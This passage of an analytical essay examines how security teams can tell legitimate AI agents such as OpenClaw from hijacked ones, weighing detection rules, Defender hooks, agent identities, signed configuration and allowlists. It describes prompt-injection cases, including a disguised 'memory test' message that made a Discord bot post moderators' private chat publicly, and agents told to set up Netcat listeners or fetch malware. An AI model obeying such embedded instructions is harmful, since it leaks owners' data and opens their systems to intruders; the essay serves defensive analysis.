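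Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, analyzed a sample from the malware researchers MalwareHunterTeam and wrote the post. This appears to be the only published analysis. The post names the tools Claude used and separates observations from guesses, which would help another analyst check the work. The connection to the password-guessing server most needs checking, because much of the case against the program depends on it and the server's owner could change or remove the panel at any time.

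### When ordinary work looks like an attack

Claude did this analysis as an agent, handling a suspicious program and running reverse-engineering tools. A behavioral rule might well have flagged that activity. Coding agents also do routine things that resemble an intrusion, such as reading access keys, downloading software and running long series of commands.

In *When Agents Go Rogue*, researchers at the security company Trellix describe asking OpenClaw to save the contents of the clipboard to a file, to download a network tool called Netcat and have it wait for a connection, and to write a clean-up script that Windows would run on a schedule. OpenClaw did all three, using PowerShell and the Windows task scheduler. Malware does the same things to steal copied passwords, let an intruder in and survive a restart.

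Trellix argues that the record of processes would look identical if these orders had come from a hidden instruction on a web page. Trellix seems to have tested only direct requests, but the claim is plausible because OpenClaw passes a command to the operating system in the same way whether it originated with the owner or in a stranger's text. The tests used older versions of OpenClaw, and Trellix notes that current ones no longer have the flaws it examined.

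Trellix proposes rules that flag OpenClaw when it starts PowerShell and a download tool, or when it creates a scheduled task. It calls cutting off such activity the only "mathematically sound defense". But people often ask agents to download files and schedule scripts, so the rules would interrupt legitimate work as well as catch hijacked agents.

The context that helps analysts judge PowerShell is less useful for agent frameworks. PowerShell started by Word is suspicious, but an agent's PowerShell always has the agent as its parent process and runs under the owner's account, whether the activity is legitimate or malicious. The command line is often new because the model writes it for the task. Activity at 3 a.m. may only be a scheduled report.

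Kaspersky's *OpenClaw threats* recommends using the rules that detect living off the land, but says a security team must first work out what is normal for each agent. Its warning signs include a program that reads all of someone's email, or scans folders at fixed intervals outside working hours. An agent that prepares a nightly summary would do both. As with other system tools, legitimate commands will vastly outnumber malicious ones, so most alerts could be false.

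There is little data on how often this happens. Trellix gives no false-alarm rate for its rules, and Microsoft gives none in its October announcement. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* comes closest to measuring it. In the year to June 29, 2026, Sophos' response team tagged 86 cases for AI involvement, and a review confirmed hostile AI activity in 34 of them, about 40%. The other 52 may have been real attacks without hostile AI, so these figures don't give a false-alarm rate. They suggest that experienced analysts can find it hard to recognize AI's part in an incident.

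Microsoft tries to recover the missing context by inspecting the agent as it works. Some agents have hooks, points at which another program can examine what is happening. Defender uses them to read the user's request, the agent's next action, and the result. According to pisinger's *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, Defender can detect only the later behavior on the computer if the agent has no hooks. Hooks let it determine, for example, that a command to upload a file came from a web page and not from the user.

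According to Microsoft's *defender news* page, this protection became generally available on Windows on November 17, with OpenClaw among the supported agents. Administrators can start in audit mode to check its accuracy, then have Defender block what it detects, but each company has to measure its own false alarms. Hooks also depend on the agent's developer, and an intruder who brings a modified agent can presumably leave them out. For some agents without hooks, Defender inspects network traffic instead.

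CrowdStrike sells a similar filter and tested it with an OpenClaw bot on Discord, a chat service. The bot answered newcomers' questions in a public channel but could also read the moderators' private one. A message disguised as a memory test asked the bot to repeat the last message from nearly every channel, and it posted the moderators' conversation in public. When CrowdStrike's filter was in place, it blocked the same message. One blocked message is little evidence of how the filter would handle better-disguised ones, or how many harmless requests it would stop. Judging the bot's processes would not have helped, because the bot had only read and posted messages, which was its job.

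### Proposed remedies

The simplest of several proposals for giving analysts facts that a file can't supply is to record who installed an agent and who controls it. Defender's inventory already ties each agent to a device and a user account. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) adds that the inventory also shows whether the agent approves its own actions and which outside services it can use. An analyst can search for agents that run without approval under a powerful account, which is more useful than asking whether OpenClaw is dangerous.

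The inventory still wouldn't resolve the main question in the Cline case, because the install script ran under the programmer's account and the unwanted OpenClaw would have looked like the programmer's own. It might not have appeared at all, since Defender finds agents by observing their activity. To show what happened, the record would have to include the program that started the installation, which was npm installing the Cline package. This seems achievable because EDR products can already record these process chains.

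Microsoft Defender's inventory also omits some detail because it lists each type of agent only once per user on each computer. If someone runs Claude Code in 15 project folders, the inventory shows one agent. This keeps the list short, but each folder may contain its own instructions, and a planted AGENTS.md file in one of them would not create a new entry.

Another proposal is to give agents their own identities. An agent that works through its owner's account can reach everything the owner can. In Shteinberg's example, a copy of ChatGPT on someone's computer had no cloud permissions of its own, but it could reach stored files, servers and an encryption key through the user's account. Microsoft's Agent 365, a management product, also supports agents with separate credentials. CyberArk's *How autonomous AI agents like OpenClaw are reshaping enterprise identity security* points out that an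 administrator could then suspend the agent's identity and stop its processes without logging the employee out.

Giving an agent its own identity would make the records much clearer, since its commands would no longer appear under the employee's name. If the company gave that identity few permissions, it would also limit the damage the agent could do. Kaspersky recommends a separate account for every experiment, with access that expires quickly. Separate accounts take effort to set up, and the agent becomes less useful with each permission it loses. Once all of a company's legitimate agents have identities, an intruder's unregistered agent will stand out.

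ScreenConnect's signature once covered the program but not the settings that intruders changed. With signed configuration, an agent would start only if its owner, or the owner's company, had signed its network settings, linked accounts and list of skills. The npm package that opened OpenClaw's Gateway to outsiders would then have needed a valid signature for the changed settings. The company would have to keep the signing key off the employee's computer, because a script with the employee's permissions could otherwise use it.

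This would work only for settings that change rarely. OpenClaw also saves notes from its tasks and uses them later, and Kaspersky warns that one successful malicious instruction can corrupt that memory for a long time. Nobody can sign the memory, or the next web page the agent reads, in advance. Microsoft made the same point in February, writing that OpenClaw moves the boundary of execution from fixed program code to "dynamically supplied content".

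Allowlists are the most familiar remedy and the easiest to adopt now. A company can permit certain agents and block the rest, as it can with RMM programs. Kaspersky suggests a closed list of vetted skills, and CyberArk recommends listing the commands and folders an agent may use. Microsoft can also restrict an agent's connections to approved web destinations, which would make it harder to send stolen data to an attacker's server.

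Agents can be hard to block without disrupting other programs because they rely on much of the same underlying software. *New Local AI Agent Security Baseline in MS Intune*, a guide for administrators, describes settings that block OpenClaw partly by restricting internet access for Node.js, which OpenClaw runs on. Microsoft warns that these settings may miss some ways of running OpenClaw and may interfere with legitimate programs that need the same software.

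Bans can also push people toward their own computers, where the company can't monitor what they run. Kaspersky says a flat ban is rarely productive, and McKerchar wants any refusal to come with a list of safer tools. An intruder can take over an approved agent, so the list, like one for RMM programs, would need to name the accounts and servers allowed to control each agent.

Most of these remedies depend on an employer with a security team. Defender's agent inventory comes with its more expensive business plans, and Agent 365 costs $15 per user a month. People who use OpenClaw at home have to set up their own controls. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, advises users to add their own safeguards, because OpenClaw has few, and to give it as little access as possible.

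### Whether analysts need new methods

McKerchar makes the best case that existing methods are enough. He notes that there is no universally accepted test for malware and that analysts often rely on "I know it when I see it". Security teams have always managed flawed programs and fallible people with several overlapping defenses, and he expects them to manage agents the same way, which would make OpenClaw one more troublesome program among the many they have handled.

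The evidence so far gives him some support. StepSecurity flagged the Cline release in 14 minutes without assessing OpenClaw. Sophos found that attackers who exploit interest in AI often deliver ordinary malware under a famous name, which existing products can detect. In the table, consent and configuration were enough to distinguish the user's agent from one installed silently and one that follows an intruder's instructions. Analysts had applied both tests to remote support programs for years.

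One objection to McKerchar's position is that an agent can pass all of those tests and still follow an instruction hidden in an email. Its owner may have chosen it, set it up carefully and connected it to the right accounts, and neither the owner's consent nor the configuration changes when the agent reads the email. McKerchar acknowledges that language models can't reliably separate instructions from data, and that nobody knows whether this problem can be solved. Older software had similar flaws, but its developers could usually fix each one.

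Sophos' case numbers include only incidents that somebody noticed, so they don't settle the matter. An agent that forwards a confidential file on a stranger's instructions may leave no trace except an email from the owner's account.

The old rules also produce odd results when applied to such an agent. If the hidden instruction told OpenClaw to download malware, Kaspersky's rule on riskware would classify it as a trojan while it followed that instruction and as a legitimate assistant again at the next request. Removing OpenClaw would deprive the owner of a useful program and leave the email containing the instruction in the inbox, where another agent could read it. Blocking only the download makes more sense, but the security product would then have to check each action against what the owner asked for, and malware labels were not designed for that.
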